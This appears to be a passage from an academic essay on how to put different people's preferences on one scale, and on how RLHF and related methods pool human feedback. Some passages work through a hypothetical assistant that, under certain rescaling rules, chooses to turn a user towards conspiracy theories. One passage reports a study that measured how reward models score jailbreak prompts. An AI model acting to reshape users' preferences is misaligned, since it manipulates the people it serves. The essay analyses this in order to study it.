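One objection is that the rule works like a badly designed thermometer. Suppose chemists set each liquid's freezing point to 0 and its boiling point to 1. In a room at 20 °C, water would read 0.20 and ethanol about 0.70, though both are at the same temperature. Hausman replied that ethanol is "hotter" if the word means only a higher reading on this scale, and that the chemists need a better concept. This seems right, but on his account a designer who cares about anything besides position in a ranking has no reason to accept equal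 ranges.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, gives an example of what a person's position on the scale leaves out. John is depressed even when he gets his best option, while another man is happy with his. Even if we could read both their minds, the rule would require us to call them equally well off. A defender might answer that nobody's best option could leave him depressed, but this claim links choices to feelings, and the rule was supposed to make feelings unnecessary. In a 1996 reply, Weintraub also rejected Hausman's arguments that equalizing ranges is the only way to compare preferences. She added that his demand for morally acceptable comparisons, if sound, would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

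### Mild and intense concerns

Suppose the assistant must choose between two restaurants. One cooks with nuts, which would put Ruth in hospital, and Sam finds the other slightly dull. If these two options set each person's range, Ruth's stay in hospital counts exactly as much as Sam's boredom.

We could set the ranges by whole lives instead. A stay in hospital would then take up a fair part of Ruth's range, and a dull dinner hardly any of Sam's. But this doesn't help if Sam is mild about everything. If his best life is only a little better for him than his worst, the rule stretches his small concerns until they fill the same range as Ruth's large ones. Grilo objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would then be as good as a human's. (Only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, as one reader replied.)

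John Rawls objected that if everyone's best counts the same, an easy way to raise the total is to teach people simple desires. This is a practical concern with an AI system that can change what people want. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, if we rescale each Bob's rewards to run from 0 to 1, natural Bob gives 1 to inaction and 0 to influence, while influenced Bob does the reverse. Under real-time reward, inaction now earns 1 at every step, while constant influence earns 0 at the first step and 1 at each later one. The assistant therefore leaves Bob alone over any horizon, which is an improvement.

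Now suppose that natural Bob's favourite thing is an evening with friends, which he values at 20 and the assistant can't arrange. On his rescaled values, inaction drops to 110/120, or about 0.92, per step. Influenced Bob's favourite thing is conspiracy theories, which the assistant can always supply, so he still gives them 1. Over thirteen steps, inaction earns 11.9 and influence earns 12, so the assistant converts Bob because it can provide his new self's favourite thing but not his natural self's.

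### Equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend a rule that uses all of a person's values, not just the highest and lowest. They developed it mainly for moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might weight the value each theory assigns to an option by her confidence in that theory, but moral theories, like people, have no common unit of value.

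They give a case in which equal ranges goes badly wrong. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family with a lie. On the absolutist theory, nearly every act is at the top or the bottom of the scale, so the difference between lying and not lying is the whole range. On utilitarianism, a few deaths are a tiny fraction of the range. Equal ranges therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

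The same thing could happen between people. Someone who judges everything as either acceptable or unacceptable would get far more influence over everyday decisions than someone who makes finer distinctions.

The alternative is to make everyone's values equally spread out:

V_i(x) = (U_i(x) − mean_i) / SD_i.

Here mean_i is the person's average value across the options, and SD_i is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from that mean. The variance is the standard deviation squared, so equalising one equalises the other. We can leave out the mean because subtracting it doesn't affect which option wins. In the weekend example, Ruth's standard deviation is 8.53 and Sam's is 0.5. Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation and adding the results gives 2.35 for A, 2.12 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. The assistant therefore picks A, whereas it picked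 B when the ranges were equalised.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge such rules by whether they give each theory, or each person, an "equal say". One of their two ways to make this precise is geometrical. If we treat a person's values for the options as the coordinates of a point, someone who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the decision. The further a person is from that line, the more say she has. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, we get equal ranges again, and if we add up the differences, we get another rule.

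The other way borrows from the study of voting. It looks at how much better we expect decisions to be, by a theory's standards, when everyone becomes slightly more confident in that theory. Equal variance is the only rule that makes this gain the same for every theory when the gain is measured in the unit the rule itself sets. If we count only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, ignoring the stakes, we should instead equalise the average gap between pairs of options.

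In the weekend example, whether A or B ranks higher depends on the choice of rule. Moving from B to A gives Ruth 19 more of her units and Sam 1 fewer of his. A therefore ranks higher if the rule makes one of Sam's units worth fewer than 19 of Ruth's.

| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Worth of Sam's unit in Ruth's units | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (equal ranges) | 20 | B |
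| Best minus average | 29.5 | B |
| Average minus worst | 10.5 | A |
| Standard deviation (equal variance) | 17.05 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 10.5 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 15.25 | A |

Amartya Sen mentioned a version of the third rule, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli the second, each to show that equalising ranges is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules because the rules treat mirror-image cases differently. If Ruth loves one option in four and is indifferent between the rest, while Sam hates one in four and is indifferent between the rest, equalising "average minus worst" gives Ruth three times Sam's range. Equalising "best minus average" gives Sam three times Ruth's range.

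They tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best rule of this kind. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. He was surprised to find that equal ranges, which he calls the dumbest rule, has the best formal properties.

### Options that nobody would choose

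One of those properties concerns duplicates. Suppose A is a trip to the coast, and someone lists it twice, once in a red car and once in a blue one. Neither Ruth nor Sam cares about the colour. Ruth's standard deviation rises to 9.64 and Sam's falls slightly to 0.49. This lowers A's score to 2.07 and raises B's to 2.14, so A now loses because it was listed twice. Under equal ranges, duplicates make no difference, since they don't change anyone's best or worst option.

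Adding a new option E, which Ruth values at −20 and Sam at 0, has a similar effect. Nobody would choose E, but it raises Ruth's standard deviation to 12.66, so each of her units counts for less. A now scores 1.58 and B scores 2.12, so the equal-variance choice switches from A to B.

Equal ranges still picks B when we add E, but it can have the same problem with other options. Suppose we instead add an option that Ruth values at 0 and Sam at −1. Sam's range doubles, so B is now worth only half a point to him. A scores 1 and B scores 0.55, so equal ranges switches from B to A.

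If options that nobody would choose can change the result, a designer needs to decide which options to count. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish "narrow" rules, which rescale values separately for each decision, from "broad" ones, which rescale them once, using all the decisions that might come up.

Narrow rules are easier to use, but their recommendations can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. When there are only two options, every rule in the table gives everyone who has a preference the same gap between the two scores. Choosing the option with the higher sum then amounts to majority voting, which Condorcet showed can produce such circles. Narrow rules also can't reflect that a decision matters more to one person than to another, which is why the hospital and the dull dinner came out equal.

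Broad rules avoid both problems but require a list of possible decisions and the probability of each. If the list is mostly about food, which Ruth feels strongly about, her values will be very spread out, and the rule will shrink all of them, including her views about medicine. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would use the probabilities the decision-maker had before learning anything about the world. They say they are describing what makes a decision correct rather than how to reach one, and accept that people will often be unable to apply the rule, but a designer needs a rule that a program can apply.

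### An estimate or an equal say?

"Equal ranges" might be a factual claim about people, that the distance from best to worst is the same for everyone, or a claim about fairness, that everyone should have the same influence on the decision however strongly they feel.

Asking what a designer would do with new evidence can show whether she is using equal ranges as an estimate or as a kind of vote. Suppose she learns that Sam hardly cares what happens at the weekend. If equal ranges were her estimate of how much people care, she should now give his values less weight. If they were a kind of vote, she can ignore the evidence, since people don't lose their vote for being only mildly interested in an election.

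As an estimate, the assumption of equal ranges is hard to believe. People's lives, tastes and temperaments vary, and there's no obvious reason for these differences to cancel out exactly at the top and bottom of everyone's ranking. Equal variance has the same problem. A designer with no other evidence might still use either assumption as a first guess, but she should correct it as she learns more.

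The fairness reading is more plausible. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention the "utility monster", an imaginary person whose preferences are so strong that he would get his way in everything if we added up values. Someone might accept that his preferences are that strong and still refuse to let him decide for everyone. Someone else might think there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger but still want a reasonable way to reach an agreement.

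They also consider the objection that the idea of being unfair to a moral theory makes no sense. If a decision is unimportant under a theory, we should presumably represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say tells us anything about how the theories really compare. The objection has less force for Ruth and Sam, because people can be treated unfairly.

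But a designer who gives people an equal say can't also claim to be maximising their total well-being, because the two aims differ whenever one person has more at stake, as Ruth did with the nuts. Equal say is also awkward to apply to one person's changing selves. The designer must first decide which Alices count, and whether that includes ones who will exist only if the assistant soothes her.

### Just noticeable differences

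The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed another common unit in 1881, the smallest improvement that a person can notice. Psychologists measure something similar in perception. For example, they find the smallest difference between two weights that a person identifies correctly a set share of the time, usually 75%.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, apply this idea to preferences. Nobody can tell a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two grains from three, but people certainly notice the difference between none and a spoonful. In their model, a person prefers x to y only if

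U_i(x) − U_i(y) > δ_i,

where δ_i is her threshold. Counting how many thresholds fit between two options gives the size of the difference, to within about one threshold. The rule then adds up everyone's values measured in these steps:

W = U₁/δ₁ + U₂/δ₂ + … + Uₙ/δₙ.

They derive this sum from a condition they call Consistency. If only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and be indifferent when she can't tell the difference. Ng, who reached much the same result by another route in 1975, explains why this condition is enough. Each time one person's situation improves by one noticeable step, society's must also improve by one noticeable step, whoever the person is and however well off the others are, so everyone's steps count equally.

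The rule fits many common judgements. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra hundred metres from the car park, while others may not, so she should get the nearest space. A hundred dollars probably makes a less noticeable difference to a rich person than to a poor one. The rule also uses ordinary choices as its evidence, which many economists had thought could never support comparisons between people.

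Ng points out that Consistency is reasonable only if people don't care about each other's goods and nothing shared changes. Changing the thermostat in a shared flat breaks this condition. He suggests holding everyone else's welfare fixed instead of their goods, but then the rule needs evidence beyond people's choices. The rule also compares only gains and losses, so it doesn't provide the common zero that real-time reward needs.

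A more basic problem is that noticing a difference isn't the same as caring about it. Suppose Ruth notices half-degree changes in room temperature and Sam notices only two-degree changes. Turning the heating up from 18 to 22 degrees is then eight steps better for Ruth and two steps worse for Sam, so under the rule the heating goes up. But each of Sam's steps may matter more to him than several of Ruth's do to her. Setting β to 1 for everyone in the Bradley–Terry model has the same effect. Developers usually do this already, and just noticeable differences give them a possible argument for it, but the argument works only if people who choose more consistently have more at stake.

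Argenziano and Gilboa do not claim that society must count everyone's steps equally just because it can compare them. They and Ng also disagree about small transfers. Suppose we take one cent from Sam, who doesn't notice, and give it to Ruth, who does. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's main assumption would justify this, although it seems deceptive. Ng replies that their own sum would justify it too.

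### Matching one difference

Instead of looking at all of a person's values, a designer could pick a single difference that she believes is equally important to everyone and use it as the unit. Richard Pettigrew suggests this approach for a person's earlier and later selves. If L and H are the two outcomes that define the difference, the rescaled values are

V_i(x) = (U_i(x) − U_i(L)) / (U_i(H) − U_i(L)).

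For Alice, L might be a night with toothache and H a night without it. Worried Alice's learned reward was 16 higher for refusing fast food than for ordering it, and later Alice's was 10 higher for ordering. Suppose the gap between L and H is 4 on worried Alice's scale and 10 on later Alice's. Worried Alice then prefers refusing by 4 times her toothache gap, and later Alice prefers ordering by 1 times hers, so the assistant refuses. Adding options to the list doesn't change this, because the unit depends only on L and H.

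The choice of difference matters. If we use a week's holiday instead, and the gap is 8 for worried Alice and 2 for later Alice, refusing is worth 2 holidays and ordering is worth 5, so the assistant places the order. The two Alices can't agree about both toothache and holidays, and their choices don't show which they agree about. Toothache seems the better choice, since there is little reason to think a change of attitude to burgers would alter how much a toothache hurts.

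Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a more extreme example from moral philosophy. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, and total utilitarianism by the sum. It seems natural to put the two theories on one scale by giving them equal values for worlds with only one person. In a world of billions, however, the stakes are then so much higher under total utilitarianism that it settles nearly every decision that affects the number of people, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be true. If we instead match their values for worlds with an enormous population, average utilitarianism settles nearly every decision.

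### Money and time

A designer could also express everyone's values in money by dividing each person's values by what one more pound is worth to her. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed this for moral theories. An advantage is that the unit comes from ordinary trade-offs, while ranges depend on extreme outcomes that will probably never happen.

The same reader noticed that it can give strange results for theories on which money matters little. If a pound is worth almost nothing to someone, dividing by its value greatly inflates all her other concerns. Using a mixed basket of resources instead of money would help, since few people are indifferent to everything in it.

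Wealth causes a similar distortion. Suppose the value of an extra pound to a person is inversely proportional to their wealth, as economists sometimes assume. The rule then gives someone with £100,000 a hundred times the weight of someone with £1,000. Losing money also reduces a person's weight in the next decision, so the rule can further disadvantage people who have already lost out.

Time is more equally distributed than money in that everyone gets 24 hours a day. But an hour means more to a nurse with two jobs than to a retired man. In the earlier example, Ana would pay £2 to get A and Ben would pay £5 to get B, so B ranks higher if we measure in money. If Ana has plenty of free time and would queue for an hour for A, while Ben is busy and would queue for ten minutes for B, then A ranks higher if we measure in time.

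### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can check whether people use a rating scale the same way by asking them all to rate the same thing. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues published their method for this in 2004. It uses "anchoring vignettes", short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves.

Suppose Ruth and Sam both rate their satisfaction with life at 6 out of 10. They then read about Maria, who has a steady job but few friends, and Peter, who has a job he loves and a close family.

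| | Self | Maria | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ratings | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Sam's ratings | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Ruth places herself above Maria and Sam places himself below her, so Ruth seems better off than Sam even though they rate themselves the same. If we also assume that each person's points are equally spaced, we can set Maria to 0 and Peter to 1, which puts Ruth at 0.5 and Sam at −0.5.

King and his colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to deal with issues that concerned them. The Chinese respondents rated their influence higher than the Mexican respondents rated theirs. When the researchers used the vignettes to adjust for how people in each country used the scale, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

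The method makes two assumptions. First, people must rate the imaginary characters by the same standard as themselves. Sam breaks this assumption if he rates strangers generously and himself harshly. Second, everyone must take each description to show the same level of what is being rated. This is reasonable for a description of how far somebody can walk, but much less so for satisfaction with life. Ruth may give Maria a low rating because she thinks having few friends is terrible, not because she tends to give low ratings. Correcting for her rating would then count a difference in values as a difference in how people use numbers. The vignettes are a good way to discover that ratings don't mean the same thing to everyone, but using them to correct the ratings requires assuming that everyone thinks Maria's life is equally good.

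### How exaggeration pays

If people know that their answers will decide what an assistant does, some will lie. Armstrong notes that rescaling rules are open to lying, much as voting rules are, but they differ in which lies work.

Under the *equal ranges* rule, multiplying all your values by ten has no effect, because the rule divides by ten again. But you can gain by exaggerating how much you like or dislike an option in the middle. Suppose Ruth truly rates Thai food 10, pizza 6 and curry 0, and Sam rates them 5, 10 and 0. Pizza wins by 16 to 15. If Ruth claims that pizza is worth only 4 to her, Thai food wins by 15 to 14. Her highest and lowest ratings haven't changed, so the rule doesn't correct for the lie.

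*Equal variance.* In the weekend example, Sam can get B instead of A by pretending to like D as much as B and C. This lowers his standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.43, so the rule stretches the gap between A and the other options, and B beats A by 2.43 to 2.35. But Sam needs to know roughly what Ruth's values are to choose the right lie. Armstrong, who says he didn't fully understand the result, reports that Cotton-Barratt found the rule somewhat resistant to lying by people who don't know what others want. Sam can also get B honestly by suggesting that they add option E to the list.

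Under a rule based on just noticeable differences, a person gets more weight by seeming more sensitive. Someone who answers every question by one simple principle will look very consistent, so the rule will count her as noticing tiny differences. A person who thinks hard about each question, and sometimes changes her mind, gets less weight.

*Matching one difference.* A person can game this rule by understating how much they care about whatever the designer uses as the unit. If the unit is toothache and Alice's later self claims to mind it half as much as she does, everything else she wants counts double. This lie is especially hard to detect because it makes her look stoical rather than greedy.

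*Money and time.* People can claim they would pay any amount if they never have to pay it. Charging them discourages this, particularly under a payment rule like the one Landolt and colleagues study, but it brings back the problem of unequal wealth. Making them queue also discourages exaggeration, but the hours they spend queuing benefit no one.

Vignettes can't prevent exaggeration either. If the assistant gives priority to whoever is worse off, Sam can make his own 6 look worse by rating Maria and Peter higher than he thinks they deserve.

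## What do training methods that pool feedback assume?

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people, fit a single reward model to all of them, and train an AI system on the result. The fitting procedure determines how much each person counts, though developers rarely set out to choose a rule for putting people's values on one scale. Under simple conditions, the procedure ranks options by the Borda count, which treats every step in a person's ranking as equally large.

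### One reward model for everyone

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a language model, it works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Many people do this for many prompts, and the developers put all their choices into one dataset.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number. They adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula, with β set to 1, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.
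4. They train the language model to write answers that get high numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

The third step weighs one person's preferences against another's. The reward model gives each answer one number and has no information about who made which choice, so when people disagree, the number has to be some kind of compromise.

Suppose Ana and Ben compare A with B equally often. As before, Ana picks A 90% of the time and Ben picks it 40% of the time. A then wins 65% of the pooled comparisons, and its fitted reward is ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 higher than B's. The result is the same whether Ben cares very little about the choice or cares a lot but answers carelessly. If Ben supplied more than four-fifths of the answers, B would get the higher reward. So people gain influence by answering more consistently or more often, though neither shows how much they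 have at stake. The same applies when one person answers on several days in different moods.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case where pooling feedback does harm. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is a small nuisance, worth −1, to the 80% of users with high incomes, and worth 20 to everyone else. Its average value is 3.2. But if everyone chooses what is better for them, 80% of the choices go against it, so its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than that of other content and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

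*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, also contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### Why pooled fitting gives a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering or their mood. They prove that with hidden context, the fitted rewards rank options by their Borda count. They assume that data is unlimited, that every pair of options comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each option any number.

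Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons with c that a wins, and let r(a) be the fitted reward of a. At the best fit, a small change in r(a) can't make the data more probable. This requires that

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other option c, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry probability of winning. In other words, the model must predict the right total of wins for each option, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, because σ rises with the difference in reward. It must therefore have a higher actual total too. That total is the option's Borda count, up to a change of scale. (Developers sometimes add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order.)

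The same paper gives an example in which the Borda winner differs from the option with the greatest total value. We can restate it with ten people and three answers.

| | Value to six people | Value to three people | Value to one person | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone picks whichever answer is worth more to them, which gives these results:

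| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average share of wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although A's average value is more than twice B's and a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. B wins because nearly everyone slightly prefers it to C. Without the comparisons with C, A would win. A would also win if the developers showed people A against B more than one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. So the ranking depends on which answers the developers include and how often they show each pair.

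Training can magnify the small lead of 0.15. If the penalty in the fourth step has strength λ, training in effect multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.05 and the model originally wrote A and B equally often, it will write B about 18 times as often as A after training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns about errors like this, which seem minor in the reward model but grow during later training.

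Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe how the Borda count replaces each person's value for an option with the share of all options that the person ranks below it, counting ties as half, and then averages these shares. This rescales people's values, as giving everyone an equal range does, but it ignores the size of every gap. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore usually count for less than they would in a sum, which is bad for the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this could also be a protection, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

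One test of the theory used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. For options below 0.8, everyone's value equaled the option's number. For options at 0.8 or above, half the people valued the option at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count, under which option 1 only ties with option 0.45, even though option 1 has the highest average value.

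Changing the fitting method wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose A is worth 0 to both Ruth and Sam, and B is worth 3 to Ruth and −1 to Sam, so B is better on average. If B were instead worth 1 to Ruth and −3 to Sam, it would be worse on average, but Ruth would still pick B and Sam A. Any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Even if Ruth's and Sam's values are on one scale, as the theorem assumes, and so have a meaningful average, comparisons may not reveal it.

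Pooled fitting ranks options by their average value if, for example, people's values for each option scatter around that option's average independently and in the same way for every option. This might be roughly true of small differences in taste. It isn't true of the Pell Grant, where a few people's values on one particular topic are very far from everyone else's.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

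Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a real training dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some raters picked the more helpful of two answers, and others picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the choices isn't given the instruction each rater was following.

The prompts originally revealed which standard had been used to label the data, because most of the harmlessness questions began with a request for something harmful. So the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel half the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both, starting from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They tested these models on "jailbreaks", prompts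 designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one.

| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

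Nobody had chosen the rate at which the pooled model traded helpfulness against harm. Most people would probably accept a slightly less helpful chatbot for fewer harmful answers, but the pooled fit could not account for this.

The cautious score in the last row comes from distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed because of information the model didn't have. The cautious score uses the bottom 1% of each answer's range, which penalises answers that some raters would have strongly rejected. Without this caution, the same model preferred harmful answers 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary pooled model did, so the improvement came from giving priority to the lowest scores. This is close to favouring whoever is worst off, and it makes sense only if low scores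 for helpfulness and for harmlessness are on the same scale.

### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

If fitting a reward function to pooled feedback is already a kind of voting, developers could at least choose the voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide how to combine feedback from people who disagree.

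Some rules would need no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer who knows only what share of people prefers each option in every pair can apply the Borda count, or can rank options by how many others they beat by a majority. Other rules need each person's whole ranking. Suppose Ruth ranks three answers B, A, C and Sam ranks them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly, and A is nobody's favourite. If Ruth instead ranked them A, B, C and Sam ranked them C, B, A, every pair would still split evenly, but A would be Ruth's favourite. So a developer who has only the pooled comparisons can't hold a vote on people's favourite answers.

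*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, has no reward model. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with ten people, it picks A, which beats both B and C. For the Pell Grant, it does no better than RLHF, because the majority still prefers other content.

The method can also handle Condorcet's circles. No set of rewards can agree with every majority in a circle, but a mixture of the answers can at least tie with each of them. Circles may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a circle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows, without special assumptions about people's preferences.

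The comparison with elections is limited because voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast number of different answers and writes different ones as training continues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this point to Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. The difference matters particularly for the Borda count. If the model in our example writes many slight variations on C, B's average share of wins rises towards 90% while A's stays at 60%, even though nobody's values have changed.

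Voting rules still weigh people against each other. A developer can defend giving everyone one vote on each pair, like equal ranges, as an equal say, but hardly as an estimate of how much each person has at stake.

### How much value can comparisons lose?

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how much value people lose when training methods pool their feedback. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the achievable average value, even with unlimited data.

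They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. If someone would pick her worst possible answer over her best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. Their bounds use the quantity

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6.

| Method | Distortion in general | Distortion when β = 4.6 |
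|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least D | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF, free to pick any answer | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.34 and 5.50 |
| RLHF, kept close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with β | No general limit |

To see why every method loses something, suppose 10.5% of people give answer A a value of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining people give A a value of 0 and every other answer 0.05. When β is 4.6, a person in the minority picks A over another answer 99% of the time, while a person in the majority picks the other answer only 56% of the time. Across the whole population, each answer in any pair is therefore chosen half the time, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest. Yet the average value of A is 0.105, and that of each other answer is 0.045. If there are many answers,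 a method will almost certainly pick one worth less than half as much as A.

This happens because the probability of a choice in the Bradley–Terry formula does not change in proportion to the difference in value. A difference twenty times as large should count twenty times as much in a sum, but it moves the probability only about eight or nine times as far from one half.

RLHF can do much worse because of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. Suppose 5% of people give B a value of 1 and A and C a value of 0, while the rest give C a value of 1, A about 0.22 and B 0, so C is best on average. Suppose also that C appears in the comparisons about a hundred times as often as A or B, but the original language model hardly ever writes it. The penalty then stops training from making C common, which leaves a choice between A and B. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from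 comparisons with C, which B wins 5.9% of the time and A wins 5.0% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, and training can push the language model towards B, although A's average value is about four times as high. Nash learning avoids this because it looks for a mixture of responses that does well against every other mixture the penalty allows, including the best one.

Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 quite a reasonable guarantee for a worst case. That seems fair if we accept their assumptions, but those assumptions set a common scale that comparisons alone don't determine. Suppose the minority who like A are ten times as consistent as everyone else, with a β of 46, and A is worth only 0.1 to them. They would make exactly the same choices, but A's average value would be 0.010, less than a quarter of the value of any other answer. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because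 it requires everyone to have the same β.

Distortion also requires a common zero, since it is a ratio. Adding 1 to everyone's value for every answer doesn't change anyone's choices or the differences between values, but it lowers the ratio between A and the other answers from 2.33 to 1.06. Limiting values to between 0 and 1 is a weaker assumption than giving everyone an equal range, because a person doesn't have to use the whole range. But it still treats 0 as equally bad for everyone and 1 as equally good.

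Other recent work takes the average as its target without measuring it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which also covers users who differ, argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' values. Harsanyi's theorem shows that such axioms can support a weighted sum but do not determine the weights.

### Separate rewards for separate people

An AI system can give users different answers if each has their own conversation with it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this. One part of the system summarises a few of a user's comparisons as a set of numbers, z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, so it can give the same long answer a high reward for a user who likes detail and a low one for a user who doesn't. The only other information the method needs about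 users is which comparisons came from the same person.

They tested it in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks in which users had conflicting preferences. On the language tasks, they report that it outperformed existing methods by 10% to 25% at predicting different users' preferences.

Poddar and colleagues found that the problem of scale returns during training, so comparisons between people still matter even though Ruth's conversation doesn't affect Sam's. They train a single policy for all users, and the fitted rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which makes the policy harder to train. A policy that can't satisfy everyone perfectly will also improve its total score most by pleasing the users with the largest rewards.

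To fix this, Poddar and colleagues use a classifier that compares pairs of options. If an option's reward is the probability that the user would prefer it to another option, every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1. They use this to solve an engineering problem and don't present it as a theory of fairness, but it has much the same effect as a rule for comparing people. Someone with mild preferences can have rewards as widely spread as someone with intense ones, provided that both choose consistently.

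*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the work on distortion to systems that have some information about their users. Its method learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. The policy achieves the bound D within every group at once, whereas Nash learning achieves it only for the whole population. If the members of a group agree on a favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost nothing is lost.

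The researchers tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on only one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure how well each group did. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have scored 28% higher than what its members got. These figures depend on a given rating being worth the same to everyone, and the theory still depends on the shared β and the range from 0 to 1.

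Personalisation works well here because each person can have a different coffee. Brodkey and colleagues give the extreme case of two equally common types of user, where each type values a different one of two answers and gets nothing from the other. Any fixed mixture of the two answers gives users half of what they want on average, while a policy that recognises a user's type can always give the answer that user values. Ruth and Sam can't solve their problem this way as long as they share one fridge. Personalisation doesn't resolve Alice's case either, because a system that recognises her mood still has to decide whether to follow it.

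### The worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method for cases where everyone must share one policy. It learns a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences, then trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's reward.

In one experiment they trained a language model to serve a majority and a minority, one of which preferred positive answers and the other short ones. The model learned to write answers that were both short and highly positive. This was a favourable test, because an answer can easily be both. The method faces a harder problem when one group can gain only if another loses.

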